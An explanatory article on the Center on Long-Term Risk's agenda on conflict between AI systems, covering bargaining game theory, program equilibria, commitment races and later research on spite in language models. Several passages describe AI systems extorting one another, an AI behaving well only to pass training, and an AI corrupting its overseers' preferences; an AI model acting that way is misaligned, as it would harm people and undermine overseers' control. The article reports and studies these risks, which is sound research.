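# What Became of the Center on Long-Term Risk's Agenda on Cooperation and Conflict Between AI Systems

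## What did the 2019 agenda set out to do?

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a London charity that works to reduce s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) from advanced AI. It formed in 2020 from parts of two groups, the Effective Altruism Foundation and the Foundational Research Institute, and inherited from them a research agenda on conflict between powerful AI systems. The agenda covered how such systems might fight, threaten or exploit each other, and what researchers could do beforehand to prevent it.

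The agenda is Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which first appeared as a series of online posts in December 2019. The Effective Altruism Foundation presented it as its own programme and appealed for people to come and work on the questions. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton mostly had in mind powerful agents with their own goals, but he thought the same disasters could befall people who bargain and fight using narrow, very capable tools.

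The foundation studied bargaining because it saw conflict as one of three routes to an s-risk, along with malice and accident, and ranked it among the most important and neglected. An AI system that is indifferent to suffering has no particular reason to cause any. But if one party cares a great deal about preventing suffering, an opponent who wants concessions has a reason to threaten to cause it, and may do so if the threat fails. Clifton tried to choose questions that would also matter to people with other moral views. Those people could still reasonably give the work lower priority, because a catastrophe caused by an AI that doesn't care about humans seems more likely than one caused by an AI that tortures as a bargaining tactic.

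### Chicken, and why rational parties fight

A cooperation failure is an outcome that is worse for all parties than another they could have reached. Examples include war, coercion and mutual defection. One of Clifton's models of cooperation failure is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

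| | Other swerves | Other drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Drive on | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Chicken has two obvious ones, in which one player drives on and the other swerves, and a third in which both players randomise. Suppose the other driver drives on with probability *q*. Swerving then yields −*q* on average, and driving on yields (1 − *q*) − 10*q*, which is 1 − 11*q*. A player will randomise only if the two are equal, and −*q* = 1 − 11*q* gives *q* = 0.1. So each player drives on a tenth of the time, and they crash in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of games. Each player's average payoff is −0.1, which comes entirely from the crashes because the payoffs of 1 and −1 cancel out.

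If the crash is ten times worse, at −100, the same calculation gives *q* = 0.01 and one crash in ten thousand games. Players who randomise this way drive on less often as the stakes rise. The more worrying crash happens when neither player randomises. Each aims for the equilibrium in which the other swerves, and both drive on. This is the equilibrium selection problem, and higher stakes alone don't solve it.

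Unlike the players in Chicken, two states in a real dispute can negotiate before they fight, and since war harms both, there ought to be a deal that both prefer to it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave three defensible answers to what could stop rational leaders from finding that deal. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it. They may be unable to commit to the terms, because one side would later gain by breaking them. Or the thing in dispute may be impossible to divide, such as the throne of Spain. Fearon found this last answer less compelling, partly because states could take turns or draw lots.

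Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalized the point about drawing lots, and Clifton restates the argument with a war simulator that both sides trust. Suppose countries A and B dispute an indivisible territory worth 100. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 20 by fighting. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20 to B. If they instead run the simulator once and give the territory to the simulated winner, A can expect 60 and B can expect 40. Each side avoids losing 20, and the territory stays undivided.

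The deal can still fail after the draw. If A loses, it has nothing, while a real war is still worth 40 to it, so it has a reason to attack. B would likewise gain 20 by attacking if it lost. The deal therefore needs something that binds the loser to the result, which is why Powell treats indivisible stakes as a commitment problem and counts "two, not three" rationalist explanations of war. Both countries must also agree that A would win a war with probability 0.6. If each has secret reasons to think its own probability of winning is 0.75, each values war at 55, and no division of 100 will satisfy both. They could share what they know, but each does better in the negotiation by looking stronger than it is.

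That leaves credibility and private information, and Clifton built much of the technical part of the agenda around them. Powell's paper is about states, but another of its results bears on AI. The inability to commit is most dangerous when power shifts quickly, because a side that is about to become much stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its advantage later, so its rival may prefer to fight now. In his model of two patient states, if war destroys a fifth of what they are fighting over, an expected shift of more than 25 percentage points in the chance of winning is enough to cause war. This is one reason it matters whether AI capabilities will grow gradually or in jumps, a question Clifton raises under the heading of strategy.

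### What changes when the parties are machines

Clifton expected AI to change three abilities: making credible commitments, modifying oneself or building successors, and modeling other agents. A commitment is credible if others have reason to believe whoever made it will keep it.

When the target of a one-off threat refuses the demand, carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off and can no longer change the target's choice, so a rational threatener backs off. The target can foresee this and refuses from the start. Humans get around this problem partly by building reputations over repeated dealings. In experiments, they also turn down insultingly small offers even when that leaves them with nothing, which amounts to carrying out a threat even though it hurts them. Sometimes they find a device that removes the option of backing down.

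Software might make the last method easy. An agent that can rewrite itself can install the rule "retaliate if refused", and a rival that can inspect the code has grounds to believe it. Agents that settle a dispute by simulating a war could use the same ability to prove in advance that they will honour the result if they lose, so better commitment supports both treaties and extortion. AI may not be better than people at making credible commitments, though. Clifton points out that machines lack the signals evolution gave humans, such as visible anger, and that a system too opaque for others to interpret may have trouble convincing them.

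If commitments are easy to make, whoever commits first has an advantage. In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins if the other driver can still steer. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that this advantage could lead AI agents to commit before they have thought things through. In his example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullying severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for a fair split. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

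Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* responds to the objection that an intelligent agent would foresee this and choose a better commitment. It argues that agents may commit while they are still fairly ignorant because each gains by moving before the others, even though they would gain collectively by waiting and learning. Kokotajlo doesn't estimate how strong these incentives are, and he called his claims vaguely stated and weakly held. Mutual transparency could make such commitments less likely or more likely. Clifton notes that close monitoring can expose a doomsday device while it is still under construction, but also that a driver in a game of Chicken has reason to throw out the steering wheel only if the other driver can see it.

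### Programs that read each other

The extreme case of modelling another agent is to read its source code. In a program game, each player submits a computer program that can read the other players' programs before it acts, and the study of such games goes by the name of open-source game theory. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, applied the idea to the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. With the agenda's payoffs, two cooperators get −1 each and two defectors −2 each, while a lone defector gets 0 and leaves the cooperator with −3. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so in the ordinary game both defect. Tennenholtz's program comes to this:

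```
if the other program's text is identical to mine:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

If both players submit this program, the texts match and both get −1. If one player submits anything else, the texts no longer match, the remaining copy defects, and the deviator gets −2 at best. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium. The program never has to predict what its opponent will do, so there is no infinite regress of each program simulating the other. The idea is older than its name, since McAfee had it in 1984 and Howard in 1988, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022).

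It is also very fragile. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) gives the example of a second community that writes a slightly different version of the program. The two versions defect on each other even though they mean the same thing. Researchers have looked for more robust designs, including one that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated opponent's move.

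A less obvious limit follows from Tennenholtz's second theorem. He proved that programs that can read each other's code can sustain any achievable outcome that gives every player at least what it could secure against opponents trying to hurt it. These outcomes include mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but also one driver always swerving in Chicken. Reading each other's code therefore lets players hold to a bargain, but they still have to settle on which one, so the equilibrium selection problem returns in the choice of programs. Clifton adds a practical worry about two robots that exchange source code and then each press a button. The exchange proves very little unless somebody can verify that the code really controls the button press.

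### The six parts

Clifton divided the work into six parts, each with a long list of open questions. One from each, in paraphrase:

| Part | A representative question |
|---|---|
| Strategy and governance | Which distributions of power carry the least risk of catastrophic cooperation failure? |
| Credibility | In what ways might AI make commitments harder to believe? |
| Peaceful bargaining | How can parties who disagree about who would win a war agree on the odds without starting a fresh dispute? |
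| Contemporary AI architectures | Will agents that learn among other agents come to bargain as humans do, and pay to punish unfairness? |
| Humans in the loop | When do people become convinced that an AI agent will keep its commitments? |
| Foundations of rational agency | How should an agent treat links between its own decisions and other agents' decisions that are not causal? |

Clifton came closest to proposing remedies in the part on peaceful bargaining. One remedy is the surrogate goal, which an agent adopts so that threats target it instead of what the agent originally valued. Another is a more careful kind of commitment, in which an agent vows to carry out a threat only if the other side refuses a particular split, rather than demanding the whole prize. The split leaves both better off than they could expect from playing Chicken. Neither agent has to carry out its threat if both work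 out the split by the same formula. Clifton acknowledges that the scheme fails if they use different formulas, the same problem that Kokotajlo's two AIs run into. A longer procedure of offers and counter-offers might cope better with such differences.

The foundations part is the most abstract, and half of it concerns agents with limited computing power. Standard decision theory assumes a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real machine does. In a program game, an agent reading a rival's code may have to act before it has worked out what that code will output, so analyzing these games requires a theory of choice under logical uncertainty. A real agent's model of the world may also leave out the truth. An agent that suspects this has a reason to hesitate before making a permanent commitment, and Clifton wanted a decision theory that could account for this.

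The other half concerns what he calls acausal reasoning. Under causal decision theory, an agent weighs only the effects of an action, while under evidential decision theory it also weighs what the action is evidence of. Clifton illustrates the difference with a puzzle from Douglas Hofstadter, which he takes by way of Oesterheld. Twenty people, chosen for being highly rational, each receive a letter and must reply C or D without conferring. A reply of C adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, and a reply of D adds $5 to one's own. Whatever the others do, each person gets $5 more by replying D. But if all twenty reason alike, they will all give the same answer, and then C brings each of them 19 × $2 = $38 while D brings $5. A causal reasoner answers D, but an evidential reasoner can answer C because choosing it is evidence that the others have chosen it too.

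Clifton then speculated that if the universe is infinite, it may contain vast numbers of agents whose decisions correlate with ours, and that we could in principle cooperate with them without any contact. He thought the stakes so large that getting an AI's decision theory right "may be even more important" than getting its goals right. The support for this is thin. The argument assumes a contested position in decision theory, and it needs an account of what it means for two agents' decisions to depend on each other. Clifton offered three such accounts but didn't choose between them. He also conceded that the formal tools from this part of the agenda might be of limited use for black-box machine learning systems.

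Clifton's last reservation applies to the whole project. He warned that a better understanding of credible commitment could make threats more effective and more likely. This worry follows from the one-off threat, where the target is safe only because the threatener cannot make the threat credible. He mentioned the argument that idealised models of rationality, naively applied, did harm in some parts of Cold War strategy, and he made the dangers of progress a research topic.

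## What did the research on bargaining between AI systems find?

In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché (2020) took up a question from the agenda's part on contemporary AI architectures. They asked what companies should aim for when each builds an AI agent that keeps learning after it meets the others. They treated the companies as the players in a game. Each company picks a learning algorithm, and its payoff is the average reward its agent collects over the long run. Clifton and Riché wanted the algorithms to form a Nash equilibrium and to produce the best available result according to a welfare function, a rule that scores outcomes for all parties together, such as the sum of their payoffs.

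### Learning tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat is a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates when the other player cooperates and defects when it defects. Among agents that are still learning, defection is harder to recognise, because a harmful move may only be random exploration. Clifton and Riché's version, learning tit-for-tat, works as follows:

1. The agent trains a cooperative policy that maximises the sum of both players' rewards.
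2. It trains a separate punishment policy that minimises the other player's reward.
3. It fits two models to the other player's recent moves. One model assumes that the other player is also learning to maximise the sum, with an unknown amount of random exploration. The other is a flexible network that predicts the moves without assuming any purpose behind them.
4. At the end of each episode of 20 moves, it compares the two models. If the flexible one fits clearly better, the agent treats its counterpart as a defector and punishes it for one episode. It also announces the punishment, so that the other player doesn't mistake it for a new defection.

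A cutoff sets how clear the evidence must be before the agent punishes. The agent resamples the recent evidence many times, and a cutoff of 0.95 means the flexible model must win in about 95% of the resamples.

The first test game was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs given in the agenda. The second was the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a grid picking up coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of their colour. Taking a coin of the other player's colour therefore raises a player's own score but lowers the pair's combined score by 1.

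In both games, two learning tit-for-tat agents ended up cooperating. An exploiter that simulated a tit-for-tat agent's test and defected only when it expected to go undetected also ended up cooperating. The tit-for-tat agent punished a plain selfish learner effectively, but its own payoffs were low as a result.

Exploitation did work for a while. Over 4,000 moves of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents with the lenient cutoff of 0.95 averaged −1.11 each, while an exploiter that knew the cutoff averaged −0.98 and left its victim with −1.41. A stricter agent, with a cutoff of 0.55, averaged −0.91 against the same exploiter, which got −1.81. But two strict agents averaged −1.28 and −1.20 with each other, worse than two lenient ones, presumably because they punished false alarms. When Clifton and Riché let the builders choose strategically among these options, the equilibrium payoffs were −1.23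 and −1.08, still far better than the −2 from mutual defection.

Each agent in these experiments has access to the other's reward function, so neither can misrepresent its own. Clifton and Riché thought this access was perhaps their most restrictive assumption. The method also requires both agents' developers to choose the same welfare function beforehand.

### Why two cooperative agents can still clash

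A few months earlier, in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, Clifton (2020) had explained why that agreement matters. A repeated game has many equilibria, since the threat of long punishment can sustain almost any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could secure alone. Even if two teams each train a population of agents to treat one another fairly, the two populations could still end in disaster when they meet. Clifton's example is an asymmetric version of Chicken. If the players alternate between two outcomes, their average payoffs are 1.75 and 0.5. To get equal payoffs, they would have to play one outcome twelve times for every seven times they play the other. Both arrangements could be considered fair, but an agent that enforces one may treat an agent that follows the other as a cheat.

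Beliefs can clash in the same way. A prior is the probability an agent assigns to something before it sees further evidence. Suppose a target would lose 2 by meeting a threatener's demand and 10 if the threat were carried out. The target should give in if it puts more than a 20% chance on the threatener being committed. Now suppose the threatener is committed and believes the target's prior is 30%, when it is really 10%. The threatener expects to win, the target refuses, and the threat is carried out. This couldn't have happened if both had known and used the same prior. Above 20%, the target would have given in, and below 20%, the threatener would have had no reason to make the threat.

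This extends a question from the agenda's part on peaceful bargaining, about parties who disagree over the odds of winning a war. Clifton suggested that developers agree in advance on how their agents will bargain and form probabilities in the most dangerous encounters. They might adopt a common standard for how well a probability fits the data both agents have seen. Averaging the agents' reported beliefs wouldn't work, because an agent being threatened gains by understating how seriously it takes the threat. Such an agreement would be hard for rival companies to reach. If they could coordinate that closely, they might build a single agent together, an option Clifton listed without claiming to know how likely it was.

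### When both sides are fair by different rules

Clifton's post offered a model and no experiment. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, supplied experiments, again under the headings of contemporary architectures and peaceful bargaining. They pointed out that most research on cooperation between learning agents used games with one obvious cooperative outcome. Real negotiations often have several, and the parties prefer different ones. In their simplest example, two players want to attend the same concert but disagree about which:

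| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A welfare function that adds up the players' payoffs favours Bach, with a total of 5 against 4 for Stravinsky. One that maximises the worse-off player's payoff favours Stravinsky, where that player gets 2 instead of 1. One that multiplies the payoffs favours tossing a fair coin between the concerts, since the average payoffs of 3 and 1.5 have a product of 4.5, against 4 for either concert alone. All three rules are impartial, and Stastny and colleagues call a clash between agents built on different rules of this kind normative disagreement.

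They trained agents on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the Coin Game, a repeated version of the concert game and a modified Coin Game. In the modified game, two coins appear at once. The players can take one only by moving onto it together, and it benefits one player more than the other. Only the player of the matching colour can take the second coin. The players' combined reward is highest if they always take the shared coin, but under a rule based on equality, the disadvantaged player can sometimes take the other coin.

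Some of the agents used a form of tit-for-tat with an explicit welfare function, either the sum of payoffs or a version that penalises inequality. Others used an algorithm called LOLA, which accounts for how an agent's behaviour changes what its opponent learns and has no built-in welfare function. Stastny and colleagues compared agents trained together with agents trained separately. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, separately trained agents typically cooperated. In the two bargaining games, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if their welfare functions matched, and much worse if the functions differed.

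The failures had a different cause in each game. In the concert game, the tit-for-tat agents had no way to respond to a partner that followed another rule. In the modified Coin Game, they mistook some of the partner's moves for defection and punished it, even though it was following an impartial rule.

The proposed remedy is a norm-adaptive agent, which has a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. It first checks whether its opponent is following a different function. If so, it draws again from its own set, and it punishes only real defection. The scores below come from the modified Coin Game, where 0 means cooperation broke down completely and 1 means the best possible result by at least one of the two rules.

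| First player accepts | Second player: sum only | Second player: equality only | Second player: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The worst pairing scores 0.12. Making one of those two agents flexible raises the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which one. The reverse mismatch scores 0.92, probably because each agent then follows the norm that favours the other, leaving them nothing to fight over. So different norms do harm mainly when each agent's norm favours that agent, as we should expect if companies choose the norms for their own agents.

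However, an agent that accepts either rule will end up following the equality rule whenever it meets an agent that accepts nothing else. Each builder therefore has some reason to make its agent stubborn, and two stubborn agents are back at 0.12. Stastny and colleagues argue that no design escapes this trade-off entirely. If two equilibrium strategies for different norms meet, neither player can get more than it would have got by giving way. In the concert game, a first player who insists on Bach gets at most 2, and a second player who insists on Stravinsky gets at most 1. An agent that does better than this against a range of norms is no longer playing an equilibrium strategy, so others can exploit it.

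The evidence varies more in strength across experiments than the summary suggests. In the modified Coin Game, LOLA mostly produced egalitarian agents, so there was little disagreement to observe. The strong result in that game comes from the tit-for-tat agents. The researchers also discarded concert-game runs in which training on the sum of payoffs had produced the egalitarian outcome. As in the 2020 paper, each agent knew the other's rewards.

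The 2021 experiments used small networks that learned from scratch, and they are dated by 2026 standards. Language models are trained on a vast amount of human writing about fairness, which might give separately built agents more common ground or just more rules to disagree about. The experiments don't settle which. The argument about stubbornness is more robust because it concerns incentives and doesn't depend on how the agents are built. Interest in such problems has also spread well beyond CLR. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, has more than forty authors, including Clifton and Oesterheld.

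### Proving one's strength without exposing a weakness

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) dropped the convenient assumption that rewards are known and asked what agents would need to reach efficient deals anyway. Private information was one of Fearon's main explanations for war. The paper falls under the agenda's parts on credibility and peaceful bargaining.

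In their example, adapted from earlier work on war, two countries dispute territory. Country 1 proposes a split without knowing whether country 2's army is weak or strong. If country 2 is strong, it would like to prove it, and could do so by admitting inspectors. But country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and the inspectors would find out which. Country 1 would attack if it knew the place, but it won't risk a sneak attack on a guess because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one.

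A strong country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it offers too little and they fight. A well-known result in economics is that when people can prove what they know, those with good news usually reveal it, others then take silence as bad news, and everything is eventually revealed. This case is an exception because country 2 can't prove its army is strong without also revealing the dangerous secret.

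DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution requires each agent to be able to prove its private information, so that it can withhold the truth but can't fake it. Each agent must also be able to make its disclosures and actions depend on the others' commitments. Country 2 could then admit inspectors on condition that country 1 had committed to leave the weak point alone and accept an agreed split.

DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that when players have these abilities, an achievable outcome can be an equilibrium as long as it gives each player, whatever its private information, at least what it could expect if the others tried to punish it. Efficient outcomes can meet this condition, including some that players can't reach when they can make commitments but can't prove what they know. Players who keep to the deal share their information with each other and withhold it from anyone who deviates, since the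 punishment may work only if the deviator lacks that information.

A simple version of such a commitment would recognise only exact copies of itself, which was the weakness of Tennenholtz's original program. DiGiovanni and Clifton instead built on the design that usually simulates its opponent but cooperates outright with a small probability. Their program checks whether the others would disclose and cooperate, but skips the check with probability ε so that the chain of simulations ends. Skipping the check makes the program slightly exploitable. A deviator can gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of it when ε is 1%.

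The theorem describes an ideal, and its inventors wrote that no human institution or AI system of the time had the abilities it assumes. It has long been hard to prove that shared code really controls the agent, and the code might also reveal the secrets it is supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton imagined copies of the agents inspecting each other inside a sealed box, which erases its contents if a copy tries to pass on forbidden information. They also doubted that separately trained neural networks could read each other's commitments unless the developers had planned for it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also describes having to reveal source code as possibly impractical. Even if every technical problem were solved, the equilibrium selection problem would remain.

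### Would capable or aligned AIs avoid conflict anyway?

Research on AI conflict has little value if advanced systems will avoid harmful fights on their own, and it is redundant if intent alignment (AI systems trying to do what their overseers want) is enough to prevent them. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, had already argued that aligned systems could still fail catastrophically at bargaining, and that developers couldn't safely leave the problem to them. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, examined step by step whether such research is needed. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can do.

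The 2022 sequence of posts gives two reasons why very capable agents might not reach the deals described in DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem, even though they might be expected to be good at making commitments and proving what they know. Several AGIs could be competing before the tools for commitment and disclosure are ready, when adopting them is strategically risky. The computations these tools require may also be too hard. The tools also don't address every cause of conflict. Two agents can still aim for different equilibria, and an agent that values conflict, such as a spiteful one, may not regard a fight as a loss.

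Alignment ought to help, because an aligned AI should consult its overseers before doing anything as drastic as starting a war. A conflict that the overseers would reject on reflection can therefore happen only if the AI lacks some skill at cooperation or misreads what its overseers want, and consultation also fails to catch the error. Clifton and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. Developers might lock in a design that can't solve commitment problems. An AI might unintentionally corrupt its overseers' preferences, so that asking them no longer helps. Or a catastrophe might leave the overseers unable to step in.

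They also thought that developers might make even a misaligned AI less prone to conflict. If developers repeatedly keep whichever of several systems earns the most reward, each system benefits from reducing the others' rewards, and the systems may become spiteful. Developers can avoid this kind of selection even if they can't predict what goals the AI will end up with. Avoiding it helps only if doing so shapes the AI's preferences early, before the AI starts behaving well merely to get through training.

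Someone who accepts all of this might still prefer to wait, since aligned AI assistants might one day do the same research much faster. Clifton and colleagues accepted much of this argument, and advised against working on questions that such assistants could take over in time. The sequence shows that the hopeful view could be wrong but doesn't estimate how likely that is, and they expected the real disagreements to be about such quantities. They tentatively favoured two lines of work: keeping aligned AIs from locking in disastrous bargaining decisions, and finding out where conflict-seeking preferences come from. They thought both could draw on measurements of cooperative behaviour in language models.

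### Learning to act when others can predict you

The agenda's section on the foundations of rational agency concerned how an agent should act when others can predict or copy its decisions. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), studied how ordinary learning algorithms behave in such situations. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box worth 5. A predictor that knows the agent's policy puts 10 in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box. Always taking the closed box alone therefore earns 10, while always taking both earns 5. But whatever the predictor has done, taking both yields 5 more, so an agent that learns the value of each action from experience learns to prefer it. Bell and colleagues proved that such an agent can settle only on a policy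 whose actions are all optimal given that it follows that policy, which here means taking both boxes. In some problems it never settles. By the same result, an agent playing a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent with the same policy can settle only on defection. The cooperation between similar reasoners that Clifton had hoped for therefore doesn't emerge from this kind of training by default, although the theorem doesn't establish what an agent that reasons explicitly about its predictor would do.

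*Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) addresses Clifton's worry that agents may make permanent commitments with an incomplete picture of the world. An updateless agent follows the plan that looked best before it learned anything, which lets it keep a promise even when breaking it would now benefit the agent. But it may have chosen that plan before it had thought of some important possibility. Under the proposal, when the agent becomes aware of such a possibility, it adds it to its original prior and uses the revised prior to reconsider the commitment.

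## How did CLR judge its progress, and why did its priorities change?

In *Our plans for 2020*, CLR called the agenda's list of topics "a menu for researchers to choose from" and expected to cover only a small part of it. It had six people at its London office, a budget of $994,000 and no lead researcher with academic experience, and it had fallen short of its goals for written output in 2019. To track its progress, it adopted "deliberately vague performance questions", such as whether its work had produced research that helps reduce s-risks. The staff were to answer these themselves, so most of the evidence on how the agenda fared is CLR's opinion of its own work.

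### Building a field, 2020 and 2021

At the end of the first year, CLR's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* claimed "significant progress" on cooperation and conflict. Little of this progress was visible from outside. CLR had hired six people for its research team, and it described its successes as mostly long-term capacity and internal research. Five of the ten entries on its list of public research dealt with bargaining, commitment or agents that can read each other. The pandemic had stopped the planned workshops. The main idea of the year, from Clifton's post on equilibrium selection, was that developers might prevent bargaining failures by coordinating on certain features of their systems.

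For 2021, CLR planned to build a field of research on bargaining between learning agents, covering the four middle parts of the agenda, from credibility to humans in the loop. It intended to publish papers explaining the basic problems, finish a set of software tools for experiments, and give grants to people who wanted to do similar work. It also hoped to have a lead and at least two full-time researchers for each priority area. In March 2021, Clifton posted an update, *CLR's recent work on multi-agent systems*, and CLR added a note to the agenda directing readers to it.

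Judging by CLR's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, the results were mixed. CLR thought its game-theoretic models of future conflicts had improved, and two workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted the paper on normative disagreement. But only four of the twelve staff publications dealt directly with conflict or cooperation between AI systems, and about half were on forecasting. Clifton was the only research lead with a team. Emery Cooper worked alone, and Daniel Kokotajlo had one assistant. CLR had also planned to have outside experts assess its research, but said it had not done so for lack of capacity.

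CLR's most important admission was that its best candidate interventions were "either indirect", such as doing more research, or "non-robust", meaning that it should study them further before anyone implemented them. After two years, CLR therefore had nothing it was ready to ask an AI company to do.

Two other seemingly minor topics in the 2021 review shaped CLR's later work. One was influencing an AI's values only coarsely, so that it would bargain cooperatively even if it was otherwise misaligned. CLR already knew of this idea but now began to treat it as its own research area. The other was a staff discussion about whether trying to shape the distant future might do great unintended harm.

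### The money for multi-agent research goes elsewhere

The plan to build a field had some success, mostly outside CLR. Some CLR staff had begun advising a new foundation, the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Partly on their recommendation, it committed $15 million, about eight times CLR's 2021 budget, to establish the Cooperative AI Foundation. It also gave $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University for the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab under the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. A year earlier, CLR had been considering founding its own academic institute, possibly on decision theory and AI.

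Three CLR employees set up the Cooperative AI Foundation. Lewis Hammond, a 2021 CLR summer fellow, joined them and was later first author of the 2025 report on multi-agent risks that Clifton and Oesterheld co-wrote. The foundation is now a separate charity with its own *Trustees' report and financial statements* (2024). Judging the agenda by CLR's publications alone would miss these developments, though CLR claimed only to have contributed to the field's growth.

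### Language models and the funding shortfall

Clifton's plans for 2022 included exploring what researchers could learn about cooperation from large language models. By the end of that year, this was one of his group's two main lines of work. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* gave the reason that people who hope to intervene on advanced AI should practice on existing systems. The group was developing a dataset for testing how language models behave when they could cooperate, and ways to tell when a model becomes capable enough to take part in a catastrophic conflict.

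The other line of work moved from studying the causes of conflict to evaluating particular remedies, including surrogate goals and ways to keep AIs from developing a preference for conflict. The planned research on agents with private information had also produced DiGiovanni and Clifton's paper on commitment games. However, CLR reported that the sequence on when technical work makes a difference "didn't get much engagement", and that a significant majority of the group's research that year had not reached its intended readers. The limited reach was partly deliberate, because CLR thought that drawing attention to s-risks might be harmful and so kept much of its research private. It acknowledged that this made an informative public review difficult.

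The review came with testimonials, which are among the few outside assessments of CLR's work. They are weak evidence because CLR chose them, but one is more critical than is usual in a fundraiser. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was glad that someone was doing CLR's job and had seen it "occasionally make small amounts of legible-to-me progress". He would have endorsed it more fully if it had spent less effort on what he considered obvious dead ends, which he didn't name.

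Because of what it called "recent events", CLR had cut its planned 2023 budget by 30%, and staff had taken voluntary pay cuts to make the reserves last six months. On its *Transparency* page, CLR also attributes the smaller budget to a funding shortfall. The shortfall was brief. CLR took in £3.04 million in 2023 and spent £2.01 million, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history* of the charity. In 2024 it took in £2.31 million and spent £2.36 million. Uncertainty about funding delayed the hiring of a new community manager, which hurt CLR's outreach somewhat. But the shortfall can't explain the turn to language models, which was already in CLR's plans almost a year earlier.

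### A manual that kept slipping

By December 2023 Clifton was executive director, and he conceded in his annual review that CLR had "accumulated a lot of research debt". Most of its internal results on commitment races and safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) were not in a form that outsiders could use. SPIs are changes to how agents bargain that make all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were.

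CLR's first priority for 2024 was therefore an "overseer's manual", a guide to help the people in charge of advanced AI systems keep those systems from locking in disastrous bargaining policies. It would have been the most direct product of the agenda, and CLR had been preparing material for it since 2022. Clifton thought the team knew enough to write basic recommendations, including that overseers should leave the hardest bargaining questions to wiser successors. He expected a draft within a few months.

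CLR's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024) doesn't list the manual among its achievements. CLR did write up parts of the earlier work in 2025, mainly for collaborators interested in acausal trade, the kind of cooperation without contact that Clifton had discussed in the agenda's part on foundations. The 2024 report lists the same four areas of research progress as the annual report for 2023, in the same words. These lists show what CLR worked on in those two years but not how far it got.

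### How spite leads back to conflict

The second priority for 2024 was to measure traits in language models that make conflict more likely, above all spite. This grew out of the 2021 idea of coarse influence on an AI's values. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), by Nicolas Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, examined which kinds of misalignment would be especially bad and whether developers could prevent them even if they failed to align the AI in general. Clifton gave preventing such misalignment as the main motive for the work on spite. A misaligned AI that is indifferent to others might cause human extinction, but one that wants to hurt them could cause something worse.

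Spite also undermines the reason rational parties have for avoiding war. In the agenda's example, two countries dispute a territory worth 100, and war is worth 40 to country A and 20 to country B. Suppose the territory can now be divided. Any split that gives A between 40 and 80 is better for both than fighting. But suppose each country also minds the other's gains as much as it values its own, so that its score is its own payoff minus its rival's. War then scores 40 − 20 = 20 for A and −20 for B. A split of 60 to 40 scores the same, and any other split leaves one of them worse off than war would. No split is now better for both than war, even though both countries know the odds and can keep their promises. If their spite is any stronger, no split is acceptable to both. Better commitment devices and shared information can't help, because the parties no longer have a common interest in peace.

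Mia Taylor, who led CLR's empirical research, turned this concern into a programme in 2024. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* defines spite as a preference for frustrating other agents' preferences, and vengefulness as spite towards those who seem to have wronged the agent. It also covers punitiveness (a tendency towards disproportionate punishment) and an appetite for risk, since war usually makes an agent's final share of resources less certain. CLR planned to define such traits, build tests for them, and then find out which kinds of training increase or suppress them. In one experiment, Maxime Riché was training models to act spitefully in simple games based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and checking whether the spite carried over to other settings.

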